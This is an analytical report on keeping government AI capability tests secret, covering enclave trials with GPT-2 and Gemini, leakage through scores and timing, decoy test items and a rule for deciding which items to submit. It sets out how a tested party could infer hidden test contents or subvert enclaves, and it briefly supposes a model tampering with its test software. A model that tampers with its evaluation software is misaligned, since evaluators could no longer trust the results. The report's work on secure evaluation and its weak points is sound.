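A weaker public version would be less dangerous in the hands of hackers, and a test of the downloaded weights would measure that danger correctly. The test would not show what the Chinese government can do with a stronger version. A person briefed on the draft rules told Reuters that, in the worst case, developers might have to keep separate domestic and overseas versions of the same downloadable model. Foreign evaluators could then test the overseas version with all their secret questions and still know little about the domestic one.

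## Running secret tests on a secret model inside secure hardware

If a developer keeps its model's weights private, the two sides could put the model and the secret questions together in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer. The computer would run the test, release the kind of result both sides agreed on beforehand, and erase the rest. Cloud companies already rent suitable machines, and a trial in 2024 and another in 2026 used them to test AI models, though neither involved rival states.

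### How an enclave can hold both secrets

A chip with this feature signs messages using secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for each chip, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine one. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The key disappears when the enclave stops. The company that owns the computer can examine the memory, but it should find only scrambled data.

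Encryption does not protect the test questions if the software inside the enclave sends them to someone outside. So before uploading anything secret, each side asks for attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software the enclave is running. As each layer of software loads, from the operating system up to the program that runs the test, the chip computes its hash, a fingerprint that changes if even one line of code changes.

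A fingerprint alone doesn't show what the software does. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals* that both sides also need the source code and a way of building it that produces an identical file every time. Each side can then build the software itself, or have somebody it trusts build it, and check that the fingerprints match.

In one illustration, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing how much they have. They agree on a short program that compares two numbers, confirm that the enclave is running it, and each send the enclave their figure. A model test is harder because the programs may be secret too. The developer's code shows how its model works, and the evaluators' code shows how they test.

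Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code. A checking tool confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as adding numbers, which cannot send anything out of the enclave. Evaluators can then approve code they cannot fully read.

To run a test, one side rents the machine and starts the enclave, which gives it no special power except to switch the enclave off. Both sides check the attestation. If they need to practise, the developer can provide a mock model that takes the same kind of input as the real one, and the evaluators can provide mock questions. Each side submits its code, and the other reads it and approves or rejects it. The developer sends the real model to the enclave through an encrypted channel, and the evaluators send the real questions the same way. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs it, sends the result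 to the agreed recipients, and shuts down.

### The 2024 trial with GPT-2

OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for studying private data, first tried this on an AI evaluation with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, as a stand-in for its own. The institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, as a stand-in for its secret data. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, using an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, a chip for running AI models. Microsoft and NVIDIA provided the services that verified the attestation.

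With everybody on the same call, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the model and data, running the test and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. Writing, reading and approving the code took the rest. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, say only that the run took under two hours. A government that wanted its intelligence agencies to review every line would need far longer than either figure.

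Beers and Toner point out that the 2024 arrangement hid the biology questions from Anthropic but not the institute's evaluation code. The evaluators could see the model's architecture, which didn't matter for GPT-2 but would for an unreleased model. Beers and Toner thought the basic research problems were solved and that testing the largest models would mainly take more engineering. The trial gives only limited support for this view. It showed that two organisations could complete the procedure, but the enclave held only public material, so nobody had a reason to break into it.

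### The 2026 trial with Gemini

Google announced a more realistic trial in August 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Google's proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks. The prompts, which no model had ever processed, came from the reserve set of MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark and covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. In a separate evaluation, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

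The trial used a machine in Google's cloud with a single NVIDIA H100 and an Intel processor that encrypted the machine's main memory. By NVIDIA's own measurements, the protection slows the H100 by less than 5%. But Flash Lite is small enough to fit on one chip. Trask and colleagues say that models with more than a trillion parameters will need many chips connected by encrypted links, which they have not yet tried. According to the account of the 2024 trial, the timing of messages between chips in such a cluster could leak information about the model.

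AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff grade them. Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with comments and a few numbers, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Neither organisation published a score.

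In Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) state without qualification that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical paper is more cautious, explaining that AVERI could neither inspect all of Google's code nor confine all of it to approved operations, because rewriting Gemini to use only open-source components would have taken too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this gap, which is serious because a model has to read a question in plain text to answer it, and encrypting the memory doesn't protect the question from code already inside the enclave.

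Trask and colleagues admit two further weaknesses. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have checked the process that builds it. But nobody outside Google can build an identical copy, because Google's private signing keys go into each one. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, so the company that owned the model and ran the cloud helped to confirm that the cloud was running the right software.

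There is no sign that Google looked at the prompts, and it had little reason to. MLCommons had already published the benchmark's hazard categories, and the main worry was that the prompts might end up in training data. AVERI could therefore reasonably trust Google to some extent. A government whose test questions drew on nuclear secrets would lose much more if the questions leaked.

AILuminate is also easier to run in an enclave than many dangerous-capability evaluations. The model only has to reply to prompts, and graders can decide whether an answer breaks a rule without knowing whether a weapon would work. A serious hacking test would also need a simulated network, either inside the enclave or connected to it. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would shut down if a model tampered with its test software, because the fingerprint would no longer match. But they also say that the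 chip takes fingerprints as the software loads, and that an administrator could log in to a badly configured enclave and change the code later. The hardware might not detect a model doing the same.

### What encryption leaves visible

Even if the hardware worked perfectly, the tested state would learn something from preparing the test and from seeing how it went.

| What the tested state can see | What it may reveal | How |
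|---|---|---|
| The subject that the two sides negotiate | Priorities | A request to test for one unusual skill shows an interest in it |
| The code it has to approve | Testing skill, and knowledge if the code includes an answer key | It shows how the evaluators prompt the model and mark its answers |
| Mock items | Priorities and testing skill | Their format shows what kind of task to expect |
| The size of the run | Testing skill, and priorities if each subject has its own run | The running time gives a rough count of the answers |
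| The released result | Priorities and the pass mark | The tested state can change its model and see how the result changes |

Evaluators can avoid most of the exposure that comes from sharing code by grading the answers on their own computers. AVERI's enclave only had to pass each prompt to the model and return an encrypted answer, so Google had no grading rules to approve. This works less well when the evaluators need elaborate elicitation, such as a program that lets the model use tools and try again after a mistake. That program has to run alongside the model, and the tested state will want to be sure it cannot leak the weights. Redacting parts of the program would hide some of the evaluators' method.

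Mock items should contain nothing from the real ones. The 2024 team made up its mock data from scratch but kept the original format so that code written for the mock version would also work on the real one. The format itself can be a clue. If every mock item has a space for a network diagram, the tested state knows that the test involves attacking networks, even if the networks shown are imaginary.

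A developer knows how fast its model runs, so it can estimate the size of a test from how long the test takes. If the model takes about 30 seconds to answer a question, a three-hour run produces about 360 answers. The developer cannot tell whether the evaluators asked 360 questions once or 36 questions ten times, but a two-minute run would show that they had asked very few.

Even a single percentage can reveal the number of items in the suite. Suppose the tested state learns that its model got 34.8% of the items right and has reason to think the suite has no more than 50 items. The total must then be 23 or 46, because 8/23 and 16/46 are the only scores out of 50 or fewer that round to 34.8%. Rounding the score to the nearest ten percentage points would hide the total.

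A tested state could learn more by submitting two versions of its model. Suppose that it removes most of the second version's knowledge of viruses. On the tested state's own virology questions, the original gets 80% right and the altered version 20%, while on everything else the two do equally well. If the score on the secret suite then falls from 60% to 45%, the share *v* of virology items is:

(0.80 − 0.20)*v* = 0.60 − 0.45, so *v* = 0.15 / 0.60 = 25%

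The tested state has now measured how much the evaluators care about virology without reading any of their questions. In practice the measurement would be less exact, because the secret questions might be harder than the state's own. The evaluators would see the virology answers get worse, but the enclave would hide the change to the model that caused it.

Evaluators could limit this by releasing only a pass or fail result and allowing few attempts. They could also check that they were testing the real model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest having the chip sign a fingerprint of the weights during the test, so inspectors can compare it with that of the model in everyday use. They thought then that this method was one to four years away. It would reveal a substituted model only if inspectors could take both fingerprints.

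A bare "fail" also does little to help a developer make its model safer. AVERI's confidential report gave Google more than that. A tested state would probably ask for similar help if its model failed, and explaining the failure could reveal as much as the US nuclear agency's feedback to Anthropic did.

### When one government has influence over the chips and the cloud

An enclave still requires trust. According to Trask and colleagues, its protection holds as long as the company that runs the computer and the company that made the chip do not collude. Microsoft ran the computer in 2024, and Google ran it in 2026. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA made the chips, and all five companies are American.

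This arrangement may satisfy a business that fears for its trade secrets, since a chip maker has little to gain from helping a cloud company steal them. But China would see several companies that answer to one rival government, so a second company would add little protection. Suppose, for illustration, that China thinks the American government has a 10% chance of secretly getting a chip maker's help and a 10% chance of getting a cloud company's. If these were independent, the chance of getting both would be 1%. If one secret order could compel both companies, it would be close to 10%.

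The manufacturer matters most because it vouches for every chip. It could misuse its certification keys to make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave. It also writes the lowest layers of software, which outsiders cannot rebuild from source. Trask and colleagues argue that these layers are the same for every customer, so the company running the computer cannot use them to target one victim. That argument would not reassure a government that suspected a weakness in every chip. The papers on the two trials give no evidence of such a weakness, but a state with secrets to protect would want evidence that there was none.

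Which secret is at risk depends on where the hardware is. If American evaluators tested a Chinese model in an American company's cloud, their questions would be fairly safe, but China might fear that its model would leak. China would have less to fear if the same chips were in a Chinese data centre with no outside connection, but its engineers could then examine the hardware for as long as they liked. Scher and Thiergart note that NVIDIA did not design its protection to withstand advanced physical attacks, and that AI chips have not had enough real-world testing for anyone to be confident they are secure. With Chinese-made chips, the Americans would instead have to rely on a certificate from a Chinese manufacturer.

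The owner of the test suite might never find out that an enclave had failed. Someone who copies the tests need not use them visibly, and a government that only wants to know what its rival fears has good reason to keep quiet.

### What verification researchers propose instead

Scher and Thiergart studied how states such as the United States and China could check each other's AI development. They considered secure testing "nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations", but doubted that existing chips could resist a well-funded state. They warned that if the chips have flaws that nobody can repair, getting adequate hardware could take several years.

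One remedy is to add a second, secure processor to each AI chip. In a design called FlexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", this processor monitors or restricts what the chip does, and an enclosure can destroy the chip if somebody tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Somebody would still have to manufacture the processors, so two rival governments might agree on a public design, then let each other choose finished units at random and take them apart to check that they match it.

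The governments could also set up a data centre that both trust not to leak, perhaps in a neutral country. This would suit evaluators who want to retrain the model or examine its internals, because it is hard to list every step of such work for approval in advance. The governments would still have to agree on who should make the chips, and Scher and Thiergart point out that evaluators might struggle to confirm they had been given the right model.

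Some of their other proposals would make a result more trustworthy but not keep the questions secret. Inspectors could watch while the developer's staff run the tests, or a verifier could repeat some of the tests that the developer says it has done. In both cases the developer handles the questions, so these methods would suit only a jointly written suite.

Scher and Thiergart also imagine an "evaluations bot", an AI system that both governments help build and trust to test a model. A related design, *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, puts an AI auditor inside an enclave. Neither side can read the other's inputs or change the agreed plan alone. The auditor has open weights, so each side can study an identical copy independently. This would help the evaluating state check that the auditor was fair, but the tested state could use its copy to search for dangerous answers that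 the auditor wrongly passes.

Such an auditor could write its own questions from published science without revealing state secrets. If the evaluating state wanted to test for a technique that only it knows, someone would have to tell the auditor about it, and keeping the technique secret would again depend on the enclave. A rival would doubt the design's assumption that the hardware and its attestation are sound.

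Cryptographic methods such as homomorphic encryption let a computer work on data without decrypting it, and they don't require a trusted chip. But they take far longer than ordinary computation, which makes them a poor fit for large models, and both trials used enclaves instead.

Scher and Thiergart note that if no secure method is available, a state could use cyber espionage to steal a rival's model and evaluate it. The state could then run all its secret tests at home, but it would face the disclosure dilemma afterwards, because publishing a worrying result would expose the theft.

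## Hiding real test items among decoys

Evaluators who don't trust the hardware could assume that the rival will read their questions, so they could try to make those questions hard to interpret. They might add decoys, which are items meant to mislead a reader rather than measure the model. They might also pad the suite with so many ordinary items that the sensitive ones are a small share of it. The best evidence on whether this works comes from attempts to hide real web searches among fake ones.

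### Hidden answers, readable questions

*Hashmarks* (2023) proposes a way to publish a dangerous test without publishing its answers. It relies on hashes, the same kind of fingerprint that identifies the software in an enclave. Anyone who has an answer can compute its hash, but the hash can't be turned back into the answer. Websites use hashes to check passwords without storing them.

Experts write questions with short, exact answers. They hash each answer together with its question, then send the question and the hash to an auditor, who never sees the answer. The auditor passes each question to the other experts, who hash their own answers in the same way. If enough of them reply and the hashes agree, the auditor publishes the question in plain text and the answer as a hash. A developer can hash its model's answer and see whether it matches.

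Outsiders can also guess answers and hash them to look for a match, so the proposal uses a slow hash that takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. Guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question would still take at most two minutes. Somebody with a list of 10,000 chemical names would need up to a week on one core but only ten minutes on 1,000 cores, so the delay would do little to stop a government. A rival that already knows the answer needs only one guess, and a match would confirm that the evaluating state knows it too.

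The questions are a bigger problem because everyone can read them. When the proposal appeared online, someone then writing sensitive evaluations replied that the questions alone contained too much dangerous information. The writer said evaluators would have to mix them with many less relevant questions, without making it clear which ones mattered. Even then, the writer thought some questions would be unsafe to ask among any plausible number of others. The writer preferred to have a third party trusted by both sides run the test and then prove that it had deleted everything.

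This was one person's opinion, and the writer could hardly give examples. But an item that must describe an unpublished technique to ask about its last step reveals the technique, even when it is hidden among a thousand harmless questions.

*Hashmarks* also considers adding false leads, but notes that they can make the overall score misleading. If 10% of the questions are about serious dangers, a model could score 90% and fail all of those, or score 10% and pass them all. Evaluators who mark the answers in their own country can avoid this problem by ignoring the decoys. But if the marking happens in an enclave and the tested state has to approve the code, the line that excludes the decoys from the score would identify them.

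### Fake web searches

TrackMeNot is a browser extension that sends fake searches to a search engine alongside the user's own. Its makers, Howe and Nissenbaum (2008), counted more than 350,000 downloads in roughly its first two years. TrackMeNot starts with a list of searches taken from news feeds and popular queries. It then adds words from the search engine's result pages to the list, so the fakes gradually come to resemble the user's real interests. It also sends related searches in bursts and clicks on some of the results, as people do.

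In 2010 Peddinti and Saxena tested whether a search engine could pick out a user's real searches from the fakes generated by TrackMeNot (*On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*). They chose 60 users with varied habits from three months of real searches that the internet company AOL had released in 2006. They replayed each user's third month of searches while TrackMeNot ran alongside. Then they trained standard machine-learning programs on the user's searches from the first two months and 42,334 fakes from a separate copy of TrackMeNot.

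The programs found 48.88% of the real searches on average and mistook only 0.02% of the fakes for real ones. They found every real search for a few users, but fewer than 10% for others. Peddinti and Saxena did not tune the programs, and expected a search engine with years of records to do better.

The attack depended on those examples. Programs that sorted the searches without examples put real and fake ones in the same group. When Peddinti and Saxena trained the programs on one person's history and used them on three other people's searches, the programs found none of the real ones.

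That is encouraging for a state whose tests a rival has never seen. But a rival may have read the evaluators' published items, or an earlier version of the suite, and could use these as examples of real items. If it knew which language model the evaluators had used to write their decoys, it could have the same model write thousands more to use as examples of decoys.

Sending more fakes didn't reliably hide the real searches better. Peddinti and Saxena repeated the test for one user at five rates, up to ten fakes a minute. The best program found 56.25% of the real searches at every rate. Another program found almost none at the two fastest rates, but a search engine would use the better one. The evidence is thin because it concerns one person and may involve very few real searches, since 56.25% is exactly nine out of 16.

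Another attack compared the meanings of searches, and yet another looked at capital letters (Houssiau, Liénart and colleagues, 2023, *Web Privacy*). Security specialists have found a similar weakness in fake passwords. If a website stores each real password among 19 fakes, a thief should have a 5% chance of picking the real one on the first guess. In experiments on large collections of real passwords, a basic attack did so 29% to 33% of the time, and more advanced attacks up to 49% of the time.

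Evaluators can write real items to resemble the decoys, whereas people searching the web can't change what they need to look up. The same experts can write both kinds of item, in the same format and at the same length, so that capital letters and favourite words don't reveal which are real. But Peddinti and Saxena's programs looked only at words, while a rival could give a few hundred test items to a team of weapons scientists for several months, and they would check whether each question made sense.

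### Perfect privacy and the whole database

Chor, Goldreich and colleagues (1995), in *Private information retrieval*, also studied how to hide a query perfectly, so that a user can retrieve one bit from a database of *n* bits without the database's owner learning which one. If there is only one copy of the database, the two sides must exchange at least *n* bits, so the user might as well fetch the whole thing. The owner's reply has to be just as useful to somebody who wanted a different bit, or the owner could rule that bit out. The reply must therefore contain enough information to recover every bit.

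The problem is easier if two owners each hold a copy of the database and don't communicate with each other. Suppose the user wants the third of four bits. The user picks some positions at random, say the first and second, and asks one owner whether the sum of those bits is odd or even. The user then asks the other owner the same question about the first, second and third bits. If the replies differ, the third bit is 1, and if they agree, it is 0. If the third position is already in the random set, the user removes it for the second question instead of adding it. Each owner sees only a random set of positions. Chor and colleagues' more elaborate schemes keep the messages much shorter than the database.

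One copy of the database can be enough if the user accepts a slightly weaker guarantee. Kushilevitz and Ostrovsky (1997), in *Replication is not needed*, showed how to keep the query secret from an owner who cannot solve a certain hard problem in number theory. But Beimel, Ishai and Malkin (2004) observed that in all the efficient protocols up to then, the servers' work for each retrieval grew at least in proportion to the size of the database. This is because if a server could skip an entry, its owner would know that the user didn't want it.

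These results carry over to AI models only in part. A model doesn't store a list of answers, so evaluators cannot fetch them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000<sup>20</sup>, or about 10<sup>94</sup>, possible 20-token questions. The 1995 proof also assumes that every entry in the database could be anything, whereas a model calculates all its answers from one set of parameters. The parameters take up far less space than the answers would, and downloading them has the same effect as fetching the whole database. American and British evaluators do this when they run a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines.

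The two-copy method is unlikely to help when the weights are private. The developer would have to give a second copy to someone it didn't control, and nobody can recover the answer to a chemistry question by adding up a model's answers to two random ones. The closest equivalent to the one-copy method is running the model on encrypted questions, which is still very slow for large models. If these methods are unavailable and the evaluators can't rely on an enclave, decoys can only make someone reading the questions less certain which ones are real.

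### How many decoys it takes

If a suite has nine decoys for every real item and the reader cannot tell them apart, each item has a 10% chance of being real.

Now suppose that the reader's experts can tell them apart imperfectly. They flag 80% of the real items as real, and 5% of the decoys by mistake. For each real item, they flag 0.80 real items and 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 decoys on average. If *r* is the share of real items they flag, *f* the share of decoys they flag, and *d* the number of decoys per real item, then:

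P(real | flagged) = *r* / (*r* + *fd*) = 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.45) = 64%

Bringing this back down to 10% requires nine flagged decoys for every flagged real item, so 0.05*d* = 9 × 0.80 and *d* = 144. A suite with 50 real items would need 7,200 decoys.

The table repeats the calculation for other readers. The last row uses the average rates from the TrackMeNot experiment.

| Reader | Flags real items | Flags decoys | Chance a flagged item is real, with nine decoys per real item | Decoys per real item needed to restore 10% |
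|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell them apart | 50% | 50% | 10% | 9 |
| Slightly better than chance | 60% | 30% | 18% | 18 |
| As in the example | 80% | 5% | 64% | 144 |
| As good as the TrackMeNot attack | 48.88% | 0.02% | 99.6% | About 22,000 |

The last reader misses more than half of the real items but is almost never wrong about the ones it flags. An intelligence service might prefer that to finding 80% of the real items and having to doubt every item flagged.

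The quality of the decoys therefore matters more than their number, and it is hard to write many good ones. If the experts writing 7,200 decoys got tired and careless, so that the reader mistook only 1% of them for real items instead of 5%, the evaluators would need 720 decoys per real item instead of 144.

Even a 10% chance that an item is real may be too high for some secrets. In the earlier example of a secret technique, seeing an item about it raised the rival's estimate that the evaluating state knew the technique from 10% to 57%. If the item has only a 10% chance of being real, and a decoy would reveal nothing, the estimate rises to about 15%. That is much better for the evaluating state, but if the technique would be valuable, a 10% chance that the item is real is enough to justify the rival sending it to a laboratory.

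### Hiding the subject and hiding the item

Evaluators have to decide which subjects their decoys should cover. If the one real item is about virology and the nine decoys are about nine other subjects, the reader can't tell which subject matters. But if a spy reports that the evaluating state is worried about viruses, the reader can find the real item immediately. If all nine decoys are also about virology, the spy's report doesn't help the reader find the real item, but the reader can already see that the subject is virology.

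Houssiau and colleagues proved that there is no way round this trade-off for web searches. Let *a* be the best chance an attacker has of guessing the subject of the real query, and *b* the best chance of finding the exact query after learning its subject. If there are *N* queries in all, and the fakes are otherwise perfect, then:

*a* × *b* ≥ 1/*N*

With ten queries, hiding the subject as well as possible lowers *a* to 10% but forces *b* up to 100%. A compromise would leave both at about 32%. To keep both down to 10%, the user would need at least 100 queries for each real one.

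In practice the user would need more decoys. Houssiau and colleagues simulated groups of ten queries, and none of their methods reached the theoretical limit. The method that came closest placed all the decoys very near the real query, which revealed its subject. Their proof also covers only one real query at a time. A test suite has many real items that are probably related, and whoever reads the suite can look for the relationship.

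### Priorities, knowledge and testing skill

Decoys should hide the evaluating state's priorities better than they hide its knowledge. A rival can test in a laboratory whether a supposed secret technique works, but it can't run an experiment to find out what a foreign government worries about.

This argument is right if the reader can't tell real items from decoys at all. The evaluators can then add decoys until every subject has the same number of items. In the invented suite below, 50 real items need only 100 decoys, or two per real item, to bring every subject to 30 items. The last column shows how many items the reader from the main example would flag on average.

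| Subject | Real items | Decoys | Items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 30 | 0 | 24.0 |
| Toxic chemicals | 10 | 20 | 9.0 |
| Network attacks | 5 | 25 | 5.3 |
| Nuclear materials | 5 | 25 | 5.3 |
| Radiological weapons | 0 | 30 | 1.5 |

A reader can see the evaluators' priorities almost exactly by counting only the flagged items in this suite, but learns nothing by counting every item. The flags are sometimes wrong, but the errors largely cancel out when the reader adds up the flagged items for a whole subject.

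Adding more decoys hides the real items better than it hides which subject matters most. With 144 decoys per real item, each subject has 1,450 items, and a flagged item is real only 10% of the time. The reader would still flag about 95 items on virology and about 73 on radiological weapons, and chance would typically move each count by only about eight. The reader could no longer confidently tell which items were real, but would have a fair idea that virology mattered most. The reader could be misled if the mistakes were not random, for example if the evaluators' virology decoys were unusually convincing.

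The evaluators could avoid the problem by writing the same number of real items on every subject. This would take more work than writing decoys, but unlike decoys, the extra items would measure capabilities.

A secret fact is harder to protect, because the rival can test each candidate. How long this takes depends on the field. A rival could try 145 supposed ways of breaking into a program in an afternoon if each took a couple of minutes. If each of 145 biological methods took a month in the laboratory, and the rival tried them one at a time, it would need about six years on average to find the real one. Decoys can therefore delay the rival for a long time in biology, though a rich rival could run many of the experiments at once.

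Some decoys might also work by accident. If 2% of them did, 144 decoys would include about three working methods, and the rival would have only about a one in four chance of picking the one the evaluators had known about. This would help hide what the evaluating state knew, but the evaluators would also have given the rival about three dangerous methods by mistake.

A rival that already knows the technique doesn't need experiments to tell the real item from the decoys, because its experts will recognise it. The only good decoys would be items on other secrets the rival also knows, and the evaluating state can't write those unless it knows the secrets too. Decoys, like hashed answers, are therefore least useful for hiding knowledge that both states share.

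Decoys are even worse at hiding how skilled the evaluators are at testing. A decoy will stand out unless its grader, instructions and any simulated network are made with the same care as the real ones, so every good decoy gives the rival another example of how the evaluators work. The evaluators could attach crude graders to some items on purpose, but the rival would judge them by their best work. Decoys do help hide the pass mark. If a model fails the suite by answering 30 items correctly, the rival learns much less from that number when it doesn't know which items count.

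### Public questions, random samples and split questions

Padding a suite with published questions is much cheaper than writing new decoys. The public WMDP benchmark has 3,668 questions, enough to give each of 25 real items 144 decoys. But the tested state can download the same benchmark and cross out every match, leaving only the 25 real items, however many public questions were added. Rewording the public questions would defeat a simple search, but probably not a language model told to look for questions with the same meaning. Published questions work better as proxies used in place of secret ones than as decoys.

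A third method is to write a large pool of real items and send a random sample each time. Suppose that the pool holds 5,000 items and each test uses 50. Any particular item then has a 1% chance of appearing in a given test. After ten tests, each with a fresh sample from the full pool, the chance that the tested state has seen it is still only:

1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 9.6%

Random sampling protects individual items well, but it reveals the evaluators' priorities, just as an opinion poll reveals the views of a population. If a fifth of the pool is about virology, a test of 50 items will usually contain between 7 and 13 on the subject. After ten tests, the tested state would probably know virology's share of the pool to within about two percentage points. Balancing the subjects in the pool would keep the sample from revealing those priorities.

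Unlike decoys, the sampled items all help to measure the model. A developer who sees 50 of them learns little about the other 4,950 in the pool, which makes training to the test harder. But a small sample gives a rough score. A model that could answer half of the pool would score anywhere from about 36% to 64% on most samples of 50. Worse, if only one item covers a particular technique, 99 tests out of 100 will miss it. The evaluators could include that item every time, but the tested state would soon notice the repetition.

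Testers could also break a sensitive question into harmless parts. *Words Blending Boxes. Obfuscating Queries in Information Retrieval using Differential Privacy* (2024) describes this method for web searches, such as replacing a search for "throat cancer" with separate searches for "neck" and "tumour". This gives stronger privacy but less useful results than the original search.

Evaluators might ask a model separately about five steps of a technique, each of which appears in a textbook. A model that got each step right 90% of the time would get all five right only 59% of the time if its mistakes were independent. But it might know every step without thinking to combine them, in which case the test would exaggerate the danger. A reader who saw the five questions together might also work out what they had in common, so the evaluators would have to scatter them among other items or across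 several tests.

If the model is on sale, the evaluators could also try to hide among its ordinary customers by spreading the questions over many accounts. A developer can sometimes detect this. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the company traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. According to Anthropic, they were collecting Claude's answers to train their own models, so they needed far more answers than an evaluator would. Fifty questions would be much harder to find in the same traffic, and Anthropic cannot know how many other such customers it has missed.

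### What decoys cost

Expert time is probably the largest expense. If a convincing decoy took four hours to write, 7,200 of them would take 28,800 hours, or about 16 years for one person. The best people to write them know what real items look like, and would need clearance to see them. A language model could write decoys almost for free, but the tested state also has language models and could learn to recognise model-written decoys.

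Running decoy networks would cost far less than building convincing ones. One attempt at Britain's simulated network attack with GLM-5.2 costs about $46, so running one real network and 144 decoys once each would cost less than $7,000. Written questions are cheap to run but take time. If the model answered one question at a time and took 30 seconds over each, 50 real items would take 25 minutes, and adding 7,200 decoys would bring the total to about 60 hours.

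A convincing decoy can also be dangerous in itself. In biology or chemistry, it has to look like a real route to a weapon. An expert will discard a decoy that is obviously wrong, but one that is nearly right may help somebody who knows enough to correct it. Each decoy would need the same safety review as a real item. The reviewers would have to know which methods work, so they would be handling the secrets that the decoys are supposed to protect.

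Even decoys can draw attention to a dangerous subject. *Hashmarks* cites a group that took up biological weapons only after its enemies had repeatedly said how easy they were to make. A government that read 1,450 questions about viruses might likewise start its own research to avoid falling behind, and the evaluating state would then have created the danger it wanted to test for.

TrackMeNot's users worried about a similar misunderstanding. Peddinti and Saxena mention the criticism that the program might get an innocent person into trouble by sending fake searches about "hot-button" subjects such as bombings or drug use. TrackMeNot's makers answered that users could choose the news feeds it took its words from.

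Evaluators can't easily avoid alarming the tested state, because a decoy for a question about attacking power stations has to be about something equally serious. The tested state might take a long list of such questions for a list of targets, or for evidence of a secret weapons programme. The evaluating state could explain that most of the items were decoys, but the tested state would have little reason to believe this unless it learned which ones were.

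## When a state would submit its tests: the United States and China

A rival may still learn something from a secret test, even with secure hardware and decoys. For each test item, a government therefore has to decide whether the result is worth the risk of sending the item. Governments don't publish how they make such decisions, so the rule here is an illustration with invented numbers.

### A rule for each item

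Let *B* be what the item's result would add to the best alternative test, *q* the chance that the item becomes readable to the tested state, and *L* the evaluating state's loss if it does. The government should submit the item if:

*B* > *qL*

If *B* is 5 and *L* is 40, the government should submit the item only if *q* is below 5/40, or 12.5%. At 10% the expected loss is 4, so submitting the item gains 1 on average. At 20% the expected loss is 8, so submitting it loses 3. A government that believes *q* is 10% when it is 20% will therefore submit the item expecting to gain 1, and will lose 3 on average.

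A government's alternatives to submitting a test item matter as much as the danger of submitting it. If the government can download the model's weights and run the item on its own machines, *B* is close to zero and even a tiny risk is too much to justify submitting the item.

The table applies the rule to four kinds of item.

| Item | *B* | *L* | Submit if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question from a public benchmark | 0.5 | 0 | Any value |
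| New question about published science | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Item that draws on secret research | 5 | 40 | 12.5% |
| Item that draws on a spy's report about the rival's own weapons programme | 8 | 200 | 4% |

With *q* at 10%, the government would send everything except the item that could expose its spy. With *q* at 20%, it would also hold back the secret research.

The government should decide jointly on items that test the same technique. Suppose that four items would add 4, 3, 2 and 1, and that reading any of them would give the technique away, at a loss of 40. The best item alone is worth sending only if the chance of exposure is below 10%. Together the four add 10, which raises the limit to 25%. If they all run in the same enclave, a single flaw would expose them all, so the government should send all four or none.

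It might seem that a government should be stricter about an item it plans to use on every new model. With *q* at 10% per test, the chance that the rival has read the item after ten tests is 65%. But the benefits also add up. If an item stops being useful once the rival has read it, then over *n* tests:

Expected benefit = *B* × (1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>) / *q*

Expected loss = *L* × (1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>)

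The benefit is larger whenever *B* is greater than *qL*, so the limit is still 12.5% however often the government uses the item. This assumes that the government stops relying on the item once the rival has read it. In practice the government may never find out, and the rival could train its model to pass. The false reassurance would be a further loss, so the true limit is lower.

The officials who estimate *L* may not be the ones who want the result. An intelligence agency that loses a source bears most of the damage, while the people responsible for AI safety get the benefit. The agency will probably want to withhold more than it should under the rule.

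### What a clean result leaves out

As *q* rises, a government that follows the rule withholds the items with the lowest ratio of *B* to *L*. These will usually be the items that draw most on secret knowledge.

Those items also have the most to offer, since no public test covers the same ground. Secrecy therefore leads a government to withhold an item only if it raises the loss proportionally more than the benefit. It usually will, because the result concerns one model, while the loss may extend to a source, a weapons programme and every later test. But a government might fear one danger so much that it sends its most secret item first. If the item from the spy's report gave a result worth 60 instead of 8, its limit would be 30%, well above the limit for the secret research. Some governments made a similar choice in Iraq, where they shared intelligence because they saw no other way to get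 rid of the weapons.

When a government does hold back its most secret items, a clean result says least about the dangers it has most reason to keep secret. These may include the gravest ones. Suppose that the evaluating state thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can help with a well-known technique and, independently, a 20% chance that it can help with a secret one. It submits items on the well-known technique only. They would catch a dangerous model 90% of the time and never fail a harmless one. If the model passes, the chance that it can help with the well-known technique falls to:

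(0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 1.00) = 0.02 / 0.82 ≈ 2.4%

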